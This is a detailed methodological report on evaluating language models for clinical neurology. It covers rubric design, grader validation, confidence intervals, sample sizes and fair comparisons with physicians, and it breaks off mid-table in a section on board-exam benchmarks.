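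Combining everyone's suggestions without settling disagreements can produce contradictory scoring criteria. In one HealthBench conversation, a breastfeeding woman asks how to feel less groggy on her antidepressant. The original criteria gave 7 points for suggesting that she split or skip doses and deducted 10 for recommending such changes without first consulting her psychiatrist, so the same sentence could both earn the 7 points and lose the 10. Hisada and colleagues also found a criterion that deducted 8 points for good first-aid instructions, and another that broke off mid-sentence. More than a third of the problems they corrected came from HealthBench itself rather than from adapting it for Japan.

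To keep the criteria consistent, they had one specialist edit each conversation's full list before two others reviewed it, and a group that included physicians made the final decisions. They planned for an hour of physicians' time per case, compared with the 8–16 hours it took to write a *ClinConsensus* case from scratch. Starting with existing criteria and a language model's drafts accounted for much of the difference.

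### When two answers are defensible

Specialists sometimes still disagree after a discussion, and both sides have good reasons. The newspaper Beijing Daily gives the example of a patient with chest pain (北京日报, 2026, *首次大模型医学诊断能力测评在京完成 结论显示*). A cardiologist would first consider narrowed heart arteries, a lung specialist might think of a clot in the lung, and an emergency doctor would immediately record an electrocardiogram to look for a heart attack. The example comes from a test of five models in which more than 400 doctors and a set of AI graders ranked different models first. One of the researchers blamed the AI graders' use of a single standard answer. That may partly explain the difference, but the doctors' ratings also varied with seniority and region, so a different group of doctors might have ranked another model first.

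A test can handle such cases in several ways:

- If either answer would be good practice, the reference answer lists both and a model gets full marks for either.
- If the specialists disagree about the cause but agree on what to do, the points go to the action. Two neurologists might rank inflammation of the spinal cord and a metastasis differently and still both want an MRI scan today.
- If a good doctor would keep both possibilities open, the model has to name both.
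- If the specialists disagree about whether an action is safe, the team removes the case from the score and reports how many it removed.

Models sometimes listed the same two diagnoses as the panel but in the opposite order. This disagreement was common but made no real difference, so Bassett and colleagues treated the main and secondary diagnoses as a single answer.

The right answer can also depend on the country. Hisada and colleagues scored a reply from Claude Opus 5.5 that told a patient with chest pain to call 119, Japan's ambulance number. The reply scored 0.51 out of 1 under a machine-translated rubric that still required Brazilian emergency numbers, and 0.84 under the adapted rubric. The overall ranking of 18 models changed little between the two rubrics, so a stable ranking is poor evidence that the criteria are right.

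Reference answers can be wrong even when experienced specialists agree on them. Bassett and colleagues took 20 cases on which the models and the expert panels disagreed most, and asked their most senior specialists to decide the correct answers. Nine of the ten models had a higher average score than the original panels when measured against these new answers. This doesn't show that the models were better doctors overall, because the most disputed cases are also the ones in which a panel is most likely to have made a mistake. The senior specialists could also see the models' diagnoses, which may have influenced them. Still, the result suggests rechecking a reference answer whenever several strong models disagree with it for the same reason.

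### Five ways to score free text

**Exact match** gives a point if the model's answer is identical to the reference answer, usually after a script removes differences in capitals and punctuation. It works for the name of a gene, but for few other kinds of answer. On 3,040 of MedQADE's questions, none of the five models reproduced the reference answer word for word, yet physicians accepted 59.2% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to them.

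**Text similarity** measures give partial credit to answers that resemble the reference answer. ROUGE measures overlapping words and phrases, while BERTScore compares numerical representations of words so that synonyms also count. Neither measures whether the answer is medically right, and "the weakness is on the left" closely resembles "the weakness is on the right". *BrainTRACE* (Lan, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about series of brain scans, reports both measures for 19 models. Lingshu-7B had the highest value on each, but only 6.8% of its answers were clinically acceptable. GPT-5.4 had lower similarity values but the highest share of acceptable answers, 19.8%.

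The other three methods score the content. **Key-point recall** is the share of key points that an answer contains, where a key point is one separately checkable fact or action. A **weighted rubric** assigns points to each criterion, with negative points for harmful advice. HealthBench adds up the points for every criterion that an answer meets and divides the sum by the total of all the positive points in the rubric. For an **overall judgement**, a specialist gives the whole answer one rating.

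These methods can give very different results. Here is an invented reply to the letter about the teacher:

> Diabetic neuropathy is the most likely cause, given nine years of diabetes and tingling feet. The falls and the bladder trouble could also come from the spinal cord. Please find out when the weakness began and whether she has ever had cancer, and check her reflexes and soles. Metformin can lower vitamin B12, so please measure that too. I would start with the nerve conduction studies you suggest and see her in six weeks. If the studies are normal, I would scan the spine.

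For comparison, the table also includes scores for the brief reply from the start of the report: "This may be the spinal cord. Check feeling on the trunk, ask about past cancer, and arrange an urgent MRI of the whole spine."

| Criterion | Points | Detailed reply | Brief reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the spinal cord as a possible site | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Links the bladder trouble to the legs | 4 | Yes | No |
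| Asks when the weakness began | 2 | Yes | No |
| Asks about past cancer | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks for a check for signs of cord damage | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Considers B12 deficiency | 1 | Yes | No |
| Arranges an urgent MRI of the whole spine | 10 | No | Yes |
| Says that she must be seen the same day | 10 | No | No |
| Puts nerve conduction studies before a scan | −8 | Yes | No |
| **Key-point recall** (first eight rows) | | **6 of 8 = 75%** | **4 of 8 = 50%** |
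| **Weighted rubric** | | **(20 − 8) / 40 = 30%** | **23 / 40 = 57.5%** |
| **Overall judgement** | | **1 out of 5** | **4 out of 5** |

The detailed reply scores best on key-point recall because asking about B12 counts as much as arranging the scan. The weighted rubric reverses the order. A neurologist judging the replies overall would probably rate the detailed one lowest, since following it could leave the woman unable to walk. Its 30% on the rubric still makes it look partly useful, because points for good questions offset the dangerous delay.

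*BrainTRACE* avoids this offsetting by passing an answer only if it contains every required fact, satisfies every item marked as critical, and has no critical errors or clinically important unsupported claims. But if all eight key points were required, both replies would fail, and the result wouldn't distinguish the useful one from the dangerous one. If only the possible site and the urgent scan were required, the brief reply would pass and the detailed one would fail. For the neurology test, combining a short list of essential points with a rubric would work better than using either alone.

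An overall judgement is the quickest way to score an answer, but it doesn't show which part lost marks, and two specialists may weigh the same fault differently. A rubric sets the marks for each part and the weight of each fault once, before anyone has read a model's answer.

Scoring rules can also reward answers based on very little information about the patient. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 only the first 50 tokens, or about 40 words, of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It scored 42% when a correct diagnosis anywhere in a list of ten counted, 14% with a list of three and 12% with a single diagnosis. In one case, the excerpt included only the fact that a 19-year-old woman had been admitted, and the model's first suggestion, a form of brain inflammation, was correct. The cases were newer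 than the model's training data, so Buckley and colleagues attribute the results to the model matching age and symptoms with typical diseases.

Given the same short openings, GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the available points on four of five treatment questions. Some of the missing details appeared in the questions themselves, but general advice evidently earned many points too. The neurology team can check for this by asking a model to answer each question with almost all of the letter removed. If the answer still scores well, the rubric needs criteria that depend on the particular patient. The team should also limit the differential diagnosis to a fixed number of conditions, such as five.

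### Checking an automatic grader

Scoring ten models on 200 cases with nine criteria per case would require 18,000 judgements, so most teams use an automatic grader. The grader receives the question, the reference answer or rubric, and the answer to be scored. Teams need to test the grader before relying on its scores.

Buckley and colleagues recommend that at least two physicians first score 50–100 answers. These should include poor answers from weak models, because good answers alone show little about whether the grader can recognise bad ones. The team then tests several candidate graders on cases it didn't use to adjust their instructions. It compares each grader's agreement and kappa with the physicians to the same measures between the physicians, and tabulates the grader's scores against the physicians' to see which kinds of answer the grader gets wrong. It should also check whether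 the grader favours long answers, answers written by AI, or answers from its own model family. A grader validated on another task still needs to be validated on this one.

Their results show why. They collected 9,217 physician scores from earlier studies in a dataset called GRAND-ROUNDS and had eight models score the same answers on five tasks. The table shows how often each grader's score differed from the physicians' by at most one point on the journal and emergency cases, which are scored from 0 to 5, and by at most 10% of the maximum score on the other tasks. The "best small model" is the best of five openly available models on each task.

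| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Best small model | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses for difficult journal cases | 74% | 83% | 87% | 87% | 92% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 28% | 68% | 30% | 55% | 67% |
| Treatment decisions | 84% | 80% | 71% | 74% | 95% |
| Consultation notes | 82% | 78% | 75% | 76% | 77% |
| Emergency department diagnoses | 91% | 86% | 87% | 90% | 88% |

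No grader matched the physicians on all five tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of the eight graders on three tasks but the worst on diagnostic reasoning, largely because it marked too strictly. Physicians gave an average of 74% of the points on that task, while Claude gave 57% and GPT-5 gave 59%. GPT-5's weighted kappa was still 0.54, so it often put the answers in a similar order while marking them too low. A grader like that may rank models reasonably well, but its percentages aren't comparable with the physicians'.

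The one-point tolerance is generous. The physicians' average score was about 4.4, and a grader that gave every journal case a 4 would count as agreeing with every physician score from 3 to 5, even though its kappa would be zero.

When a grader falls short, Buckley and colleagues advise training it further on physicians' scores rather than rewriting its instructions. They trained Qwen3-32B, a model small enough to run inside a hospital, on 93 scored answers from just two cases, and its agreement with physicians on diagnostic reasoning rose from 46% to 61%. Putting five scored examples in the model's instructions was less reliable, and lowered its agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%. On the emergency cases, further training raised agreement from 87% to 91% but lowered kappa from 0.68 to 0.60.

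A newer or larger model isn't necessarily a better grader. In 2026, Hisada and colleagues compared nine set-ups against the judgements physicians had agreed on. Qwen3.8-27B with step-by-step reasoning turned off came closest, Claude Opus 5.5 was practically level with it, and GPT-6.1-Sol came last.

#### Favouring its own answers

The evidence on whether graders favour their own answers is mixed. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic preference among three leading models, and Bassett and colleagues found none either. Philipp and colleagues found that four of five models accepted their own answers 8–16 percentage points more often than graders from other families did. Their method can't fully separate favouritism from leniency, because a grader that accepts too many answers from every model would also accept too many of its own.

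*BrainTRACE* gives a clearer sign that a grader may favor answers from its own developer's models. Its regular grader, GPT-4o, passed 32.7% of a sample of GPT-5.4's answers, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each passed 15.4%. The three graders were closer on answers from Claude and Gemini models, so general leniency is a less likely explanation. The sample had 52 answers, so the difference is only nine answers. A second grader from another developer is an inexpensive safeguard.

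Graders also seldom decline to mark answers they can't judge. In MedQADE, the typical physician declined to mark 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% to the hardest. Seven of the nine graders declined at most 0.51% overall, and two never did. A team therefore can't rely on the grader to identify answers that need a specialist.

#### Do graders agree with experts better than other experts do?

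Bassett and colleagues needed more than 10,000 ratings, so they used a jury of three models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1. Each model rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the team averaged the three ratings. To test the jury, they compared its ratings with the expert panels' ratings of 300 answers. A second human panel rated 30 of the same answers. The rank correlation in the table measures how similarly two raters order the answers, with 1 meaning the same order.

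| What they rated | Correlation with experts: jury | Correlation with experts: second panel | Kappa: jury | Kappa: second panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Differential diagnosis | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Patient safety | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The jury agreed with the experts more closely than the second panel did on every measure. Its lead in kappa is small, however, and the second panel's results are imprecise. With 30 answers, a measured correlation of 0.40 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.66. Neither the jury nor the second panel had the patients' records, which the original experts had studied, and a panel with those records might well have agreed with the experts more closely. The results suggest that the jury was at least as good as two specialists who had only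 the reference answer to go by.

Other claims that graders outperform physicians depend on an unequal comparison. All nine of Hisada and colleagues' graders agreed with the final judgements more closely than the two physicians agreed with each other. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.851 for the best grader and 0.756 between the physicians. But the final judgements had been adjudicated, which removes some of the individual physicians' mistakes. Against those same judgements, the physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, both higher than the best grader. This second comparison favours the physicians, because their own marks helped to determine the final judgements.

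Philipp and colleagues avoid most of this problem by comparing each of their ten physicians with the majority of the other nine. The physicians' average kappa was 0.709. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the full panel, and the other eight models scored lower, from 0.327 to 0.616. A good model can therefore come close to an individual physician at marking short answers.

### Dangerous errors that the average hides

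Most answers in a test are neither dangerous nor hard to mark, and they dominate any average. Suppose that 10 of 200 answers contain a dangerous error. A grader that marks the other 190 correctly but catches only five of the 10 agrees with the specialists on 97.5% of answers. Its kappa is 0.66, which counts as substantial agreement, even though it missed half of the dangerous errors.

Two further measures reveal this. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the grader catches, and specificity is the share of error-free answers that it correctly leaves alone. Lan and colleagues measured both by having two neuroradiologists check 60 answers from 10 patients with tumours. These are the counts for the first reviewer:

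| | Grader: critical error | Grader: no critical error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer: critical error** | 15 | 16 | 31 |
| **Reviewer: no critical error** | 0 | 29 | 29 |

The grader raised no false alarms (specificity 1.000) and caught 15 of 31 critical errors (sensitivity 0.484). The second reviewer found 28 critical errors, of which the grader caught 15 (sensitivity 0.536). The grader found critical errors in a quarter of the answers, while the reviewers found them in about half.

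The grader's ratings of general quality looked much better, with weighted kappas of 0.737 and 0.645 against the two reviewers. Someone who read only those figures would probably have approved the grader. The sample is small, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. If the grader misses a critical error, the answer could still fail *BrainTRACE*'s pass rule for another reason, such as a missing fact, so the pass rates are not necessarily wrong by the same amount.

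Adjusting a grader's scores to match specialists' averages doesn't solve the problem, and can make dangerous answers harder to spot. Bassett and colleagues' jury was about one point stricter than the experts, so they converted its ratings to the experts' scale. Before the conversion, 29 of GPT-5.1's 288 answers fell below the cut-off for serious risk. After it, with the cut-off raised from 2 to 2.5, only one did. The number of apparently dangerous answers therefore depended heavily on the conversion and the cut-off. Patient safety was also one of the ratings on which the jury and the experts agreed least.

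A grader's confidence is also a poor guide to which answers a person can skip checking. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) tested an automatic checker on 19,513 sentences from radiology reports, 44.7% of which contained an error. The checker placed 12,377 sentences in its safest group, with an average estimated error risk of 0.4%, but 16.7% of them contained errors. Those roughly 2,070 sentences were almost a quarter of all the sentences with errors.

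For the neurology test, a specialist should read every model's answers to the 50 emergency cases, whatever the grader's score, which takes a few hours per model. The team can also measure the grader's sensitivity by taking 60 good answers and making one dangerous change to each, such as replacing "today" with "in six weeks" or deleting the urgent scan. A grader that catches only 30 of the 60 shouldn't be the only check on safety. Adding a second grader and sending every answer that either one flags to a neurologist would catch more errors, but also raise some false alarms.

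## How many cases are needed, and how to compare models with doctors

The neurology team can score a model's answers to its 200 letters, but a different 200 letters would have given a somewhat different score. This chance variation is larger in smaller sets, so it is largest for single specialties and disease groups.

### The Wilson interval

In the benchmark of off-guideline cases that Lee and colleagues built, GPT-5.2 scored 23.5% in neurology and 72.7% in obstetrics and gynaecology. These scores amount to 4 correct answers out of 17 cases and 8 out of 11, so they are only limited evidence of a serious weakness in neurology.

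A confidence interval gives the range of true scores that fit such a result reasonably well. The true score is what the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar cases. If researchers repeated a test many times with fresh cases, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain it. For answers that are either right or wrong, a good choice is the Wilson interval, published in 1927. With n cases, a share p of them correct, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

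centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For neurology, p is 4/17 = 0.235 and z²/n is 0.226. The centre is therefore (0.235 + 0.113) / 1.226 = 0.284 and the margin is 0.189, which gives an interval from 9.6% to 47.3%. The same calculation for all 11 specialties gives this table:

| Specialty | Cases | GPT-5.2 correct | Score | 95% interval | Other eight models |
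|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal medicine | 284 | 161 | 56.7% | 51–62% | 38–54% |
| Surgery | 169 | 90 | 53.3% | 46–61% | 38–51% |
| Intensive care | 34 | 21 | 61.8% | 45–76% | 47–65% |
| Orthopaedics | 32 | 16 | 50.0% | 34–66% | 25–47% |
| External health | 27 | 17 | 63.0% | 44–78% | 26–67% |
| Basic sciences | 25 | 18 | 72.0% | 52–86% | 36–68% |
| Neurology | 17 | 4 | 23.5% | 10–47% | 12–35% |
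| Dentistry | 14 | 8 | 57.1% | 33–79% | 29–57% |
| Paediatrics | 14 | 8 | 57.1% | 33–79% | 29–64% |
| Oncology | 12 | 7 | 58.3% | 32–81% | 25–42% |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 11 | 8 | 72.7% | 43–90% | 18–36% |

GPT-5.2 would probably solve fewer than half of neurology cases like these, but the table doesn't support a ranking of specialties. Neurology has the lowest score and obstetrics the highest. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p = 0.019 for the difference, but that value would apply only if these were the only two specialties. The 11 specialties in the table make 55 pairs, so it would not be surprising for chance to produce a gap this large between at least one pair.

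Eight of the nine models scored lowest in neurology, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because they all answered the same 17 cases. Those cases may be unusually hard, or their reference answers unusually strict. In one case, a man with AIDS and a viral brain infection is getting worse, and the reference answer is to readmit him, start the drug pembrolizumab and repeat the brain scan. A model that recommended only pembrolizumab got no credit, and each case is worth 5.9 points of the neurology score.

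Lee and colleagues calculated an interval of 52.3% to 59.9% for GPT-5.2's overall score and concluded that 639 questions are enough to compare models. That conclusion is reasonable when the models' overall scores differ widely. They published no intervals for the specialty scores, where readers need them most.

Many papers use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For MedGemma, which solved 2 of the 17 neurology cases, it gives an impossible range of −4% to 27%. When a model gets everything right, the range has zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that with 100 questions, this formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. In Python's SciPy library, `binomtest(4, 17).proportion_ci(method="wilson")` returns the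 Wilson interval for a model that solved 4 of the 17 neurology cases.

If a model handles all 50 emergencies in the neurology plan correctly, the simple formula implies that it never fails. The Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%, so the model could still be missing as many as one emergency in 14.

Rubric scores need a different method because an answer can earn partial credit. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard deviation of the case scores, divided by √n. With a standard deviation of 25 points and 200 cases, it is about 3.5 points. Confidence intervals don't account for wrong reference answers or a biased choice of cases.

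### Cases for a margin of five points

To plan a test, the team can turn the simple formula round. For a margin d, it needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

cases. The result is largest when p is 50%, where a margin of 5 points takes 385 cases. If the team expects a score near 80%, 246 are enough. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

The planned 200 letters give a margin of about 7 points for a model that scores 50%. The margin is 13 points for the 50 emergencies, 17 for the 30 headache letters, and 23 for the 15 dementia letters. A margin of 5 points in each of the eight disease groups would take about 3,080 cases. Expert writing can take 15 hours per case, and at that rate the cases would require more than 46,000 hours of physicians' time. Few departments could spare that much time, so the team should publish the group scores with their intervals and avoid ranking the groups.

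### Telling two models apart

Suppose that models A and B answer the same 200 letters:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 105 | 10 | 115 |
| **A wrong** | 25 | 60 | 85 |
| **Total** | 130 | 70 | 200 |

Model A scores 57.5% and model B scores 65% on the same 200 letters. From these percentages alone, the 95% interval for B's lead runs from −2 to 17 points, so A might be the better model. A paired comparison uses the results on each letter. Both models were right or both were wrong on 165 letters, so those letters don't favour either model. On the other 35, B won 25 to 10. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only 1.7% of the time, which is the p-value from McNemar's exact test. The paired 95% interval for B's lead is about 2 to 13 points.

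The number of cases needed depends on the size of the difference, δ, and on the share of cases that only one of the models gets right, D:

n = 7.85 × (D − δ²) / δ²

With 7.85, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The table assumes that the weaker model scores 60% and D is 20%.

| Difference | Separate cases for each model | Same cases, paired |
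|---|---|---|
| 10 points | about 350 each | about 150 |
| 5 points | about 1,470 each | about 620 |
| 3 points | about 4,130 each | about 1,740 |

With 200 shared letters, the team could reliably detect differences of about 9 points or more. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a similar formula and an example in which 969 questions are enough to detect a difference of 3 points. That figure assumes graded scores that don't vary from one run to the next, so a right-or-wrong test usually needs more questions. Miller's advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions suits general benchmarks, but a specialty test with 200 can still be useful if nobody treats a 3-point lead as meaningful.

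A paired comparison requires each model's result on every case, which published averages don't include. Benchmark developers should therefore release case-level scores, which they can do without revealing private letters.

### Repeated runs and related questions

A language model may answer the same letter differently each time. Running the test five times and averaging each letter's scores reduces this variation. In Miller's example with 198 questions, answering each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Each further run helps less, because repetition can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

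Five runs of 200 letters produce 1,000 answers, but n is still 200. The team should also run the model at the temperature the clinic would use, which controls how random its answers are. Miller warns that lowering the temperature changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions. For emergencies, the team should also report how many letters the model got wrong in at least one of the five runs, because the clinic needs to know about errors that an average would hide.

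Several questions about one patient cause a similar problem. A model that misreads the teacher's letter will probably get the site of the damage, the next test and the urgency all wrong. With m questions per patient, the variance of the average score grows by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ measures how similar one patient's results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the team asked four questions about each of 50 patients and ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 2.5, and the 200 answers would give only as much information as 80 independent ones. A simple remedy is to give each patient a single score, as *LiveClin* does.

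Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on maths problems. The standard deviation of scores on 100 problems, from one draw to the next, was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the set had ten variants of each of ten templates. Programming tasks from the same software project were much less alike than variants of the same maths template, with a ρ of about 0.037.

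Even a small ρ matters when the groups are large. Suppose the team's 120 real letters come from four hospitals, 30 from each, and letters from one hospital resemble each other as much as Qiu's programming tasks do. The design effect would be about 2.1, so the 120 letters would provide as much evidence about hospitals in general as 58 independent letters. Four hospitals are too few to estimate ρ well from the test itself. When Qiu tried the usual correction on tasks from only two software projects, the 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time. The correction worked much better with estimates of ρ from earlier results.

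Such mistakes are common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical testing software reports standard errors that are 40–60% too small. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that handles paired comparisons, repeated runs and related questions.

### Many comparisons at once

Ten models make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, a 5% threshold would still produce two or three "significant" differences on average. Holm's method corrects for this by ordering the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest has to be below 0.05/45 = 0.0011, the next below 0.05/44, and so on until one fails. B's lead over A, with a p-value of 0.017, would be significant if it were the only comparison the team had planned, but not if it had the smallest p-value of 45 comparisons. The team should therefore write down its one or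 two main comparisons before it runs any model.

A small study may find no significant differences once its p-values are corrected. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiologists' Support* compared nine models with three grades of doctor on breast cancer questions and found none. ChatGLM's average score of 2.35 was well below the senior doctors' 2.81, but the adjusted p-value was 0.44. This doesn't show that the model was as good as the doctors, because a study this small could miss a real difference.

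Published p-values are also worth checking when the counts are small. In *Comparative Performance of Multimodal and Unimodal Large Language Models*, a study of tears in the aorta, a model answered all eight diagnostic questions correctly. Emergency specialists answered the same questions correctly 22 times out of 24. The paper reports p = 0.044, but Fisher's exact test on those counts gives p = 1.

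### Which doctors

Testing doctors on the same cases as a model shows whether a score of, say, 60% is good or poor for those cases. The result depends heavily on which doctors take part. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* cites a review of 83 studies, mostly of models that are now old, in which expert physicians were 15.8% more accurate than the models, while trainees were only 0.6% more accurate.

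In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested a Microsoft system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or model starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. The system solved about 80% of the cases, which Nori and colleagues describe as four times the doctors' accuracy. The 21 doctors, who had a median of 12 years' experience, averaged 19.9% on the 56 newest cases, and the best reached 41%.

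All 21 doctors were generalists, 17 of them in primary care. Many of these patients would normally have gone to a specialist, so the result is weak evidence of how a neurologist would do on the neurological cases. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this, and ask whether the model should be compared with a single doctor or a whole hospital team. The right comparison depends on what the model would replace. The neurology clinic's letters now go to one neurologist, so neurologists are the right comparison group.

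A doctor's subspecialty also affects the comparison. An expert on epilepsy may not have seen a rare muscle disease for years, so the team should record each doctor's field and report results inside and outside that field separately. Nobody who wrote the reference answers should take part.

A large group of doctors can't make up for a small number of cases. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, compared OpenAI's o1-preview with 50 doctors on six cases. The model's median was 97%, against 74% for doctors with their usual resources. The estimated difference was 20.2 points, but with only six cases the interval was wide, from −0.4 to 40.9.

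### The same information, time, tools and grader

Nori and colleagues gave doctors and models the same opening text, the same way of asking for findings, and the same automatic grader. Physicians checked 112 of the grader's decisions and disagreed with five, so grading errors can't explain a gap of 60 points. The doctors could not search the internet or consult colleagues, as they would in normal practice, because the published answers were online. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to finish as many cases as possible, and the doctors spent 11.8 minutes on each.

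Brodeur and colleagues' emergency experiment is a better design to copy. OpenAI's o1 and two senior physicians read the same records of 79 real patients at three stages of their care and listed diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them. To check the blinding, the researchers asked these graders to guess who had written each list, and the graders answered "can't tell" about 84% of the time.

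At the first stage, when staff decide who needs care soonest, o1 named the right or a very close diagnosis in 65.8% of cases. The two physicians did so in 54.4% and 48.1%. Epocrates, a medical reference service, gives similar figures from the version of the study published in *Science*, which has 76 cases. By admission, o1 led the better physician by three patients, 63 to 60. Two doctors are also too few to represent a profession, as the 6-point gap between them at the first stage suggests.

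In another of their experiments, on five treatment cases, the model's median score was 86%, compared with 34% for doctors using their usual resources. The doctors' scores came from an earlier study, while two new graders marked the model's answers. allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that such a gap can't be clearly attributed to the model being better. That seems right, and having the same people mark both sets of answers would have removed one reason for doubt.

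*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* rejects all text-only comparisons of models with doctors, because doctors normally see and examine their patients. This objection is strong against claims about diagnosis in general, but much weaker for sorting referral letters, which neurologists already do on paper.

For the neurology test, 12 neurologists could each read 50 letters, so that three of them read every letter. At 12 minutes a letter, this would take 120 hours in total. The neurologists would receive the same instructions as the model, including how many diagnoses to list, since a busy doctor may otherwise write one line and lose points. Each would answer first from memory and then again with reference works and web search, and the team would score both answers. Most of the letters are private, so a search can't find their solutions, but 40 are based on published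 case reports, and the team should analyse those separately.

Few benchmarks describe their human comparison this fully. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images. Of these, 49 reported a human result and only one gave a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemistry and biology tests, has a checklist that would suit medicine. It covers the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the testing conditions, and any differences between their test and the model's.

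### When specialists score badly

If neurologists score 40% on a neurology test, the cases may be hard, the reference answers may be wrong, or the letters may lack information that the answers depend on. Reviewing the doctors' answers marked as wrong helps to distinguish these explanations.

| Pattern in the wrong answers | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Most doctors give the same answer | The reference answer is wrong or too narrow | A new panel compares the two answers without knowing which is the reference |
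| Doctors ask for the same missing fact | The letter lacks information | Add the fact and ask again |
| The answers look right but earn no points | The grader or rubric is too strict | A specialist marks them by hand |
| Only doctors from other subspecialties fail | The case needs narrow expertise | Ask more doctors from that field |
| Answers vary, even with the full record | The case is hard, or its diagnosis is uncertain | Review the evidence for the diagnosis |

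Suppose the reference answer for the teacher's letter was a metastasis, and ten neurologists all failed the case. If the team then added one line about her breast cancer and most of the neurologists named a metastasis, the diagnosis would be right, but the original letter would not have contained enough information to support it. The team should either change the reference answer or keep the extra line for both doctors and models.

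Rechecking only the cases that doctors failed would bias the comparison, since corrections could only raise the doctors' scores. The team should also recheck cases that the best models failed and a random sample of the rest. The reviewers shouldn't know who gave which answer, and the team should publish scores from before and after the corrections.

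## Neurology benchmarks made from exam questions

The easiest way to build a neurology benchmark is to reuse a board exam, which doctors take to qualify as specialists. The exam board has already written the questions, agreed on the answers and set a pass mark. A research team needs little more than permission, a script and sometimes a translator, so early tests of language models in neurology often used exam questions.

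### The first large test

American board exam questions are confidential, so *Performance of Large Language Models on a Neurology Board–Style Examination* (Schubert, Wick and Venkataramani, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a commercial question bank that doctors use to prepare for the exam. The study excluded 80 of the bank's 2,036 questions because they relied on images, videos or an earlier question. On the remaining 1,956, GPT-4 answered 85.0% correctly and GPT-3.5 66.8%, while the bank's users averaged 73.8%.

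That human average is only a rough guide. Schubert and colleagues didn't know how much training the users had, and some users may have seen the questions before, since people often repeat question banks for practice.

The questions cover 26 topics. After correction for multiple comparisons, GPT-4's lead over the users was statistically significant in only one of them, behaviour and cognition, which had 482 questions. Most of the other topics had fewer than 100. In epilepsy, its weakest topic, GPT-4 answered 39 of 55 questions correctly, one or two fewer than the average user.

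GPT-4 also rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. It gave 292 of its 294 wrong answers a 4 or a 5, so the ratings would have been little help in deciding which answers to check.

### The Israeli board exam

Sorka and colleagues took 305 questions from three sittings of Israel's neurology board exam, held between June 2023 and September 2024. Each question has four options, and candidates need 65% to pass. Professional translators put the questions into English, and senior neurologists checked the answers against current guidelines. The set excludes questions with images.

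Of the 305 questions, 263 require diagnostic reasoning and 42 concern treatment. They cover 13 subspecialties. Nerve and muscle disease is the largest, with 22% of the questions. The team rated each question from 1 to 3 on three scales of complexity. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

| Scale | Level 1 | Level 3 | Questions at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of knowledge | Basic medical education | Subspecialty expertise | About 40 |
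| Combining concepts | One concept | Three or more concepts, with many variables | About 104 |
| Reasoning | A simple "if this, then that" | Several steps, with uncertain or conflicting findings | About 41 |

One question that reached level 3 on every scale describes a 60-year-old woman with melanoma that has spread. After radiation to her brain and neck, she has severe trouble speaking and swallowing. The candidate must decide whether the treatment damaged her nerves or the cancer set off an immune attack on the junction between nerve and muscle.

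#### Ten models, a textbook and a team of agents

The team tested ten models on their own and then with passages from a standard textbook, *Bradley and Daroff's Neurology in Clinical Practice*. Software cut the book into short, overlapping passages and added the 60 that most resembled each question to the model's instructions. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation.

For three models, the team also built a system of five agents, all running the same model with different instructions. The first agent rates the question's complexity, and the second breaks the question into concepts and writes search queries. The third searches the textbook, the fourth compares the options and picks one, and the fifth checks the answer and can send the question back for another round.

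| Model | Type | Alone | With textbook | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
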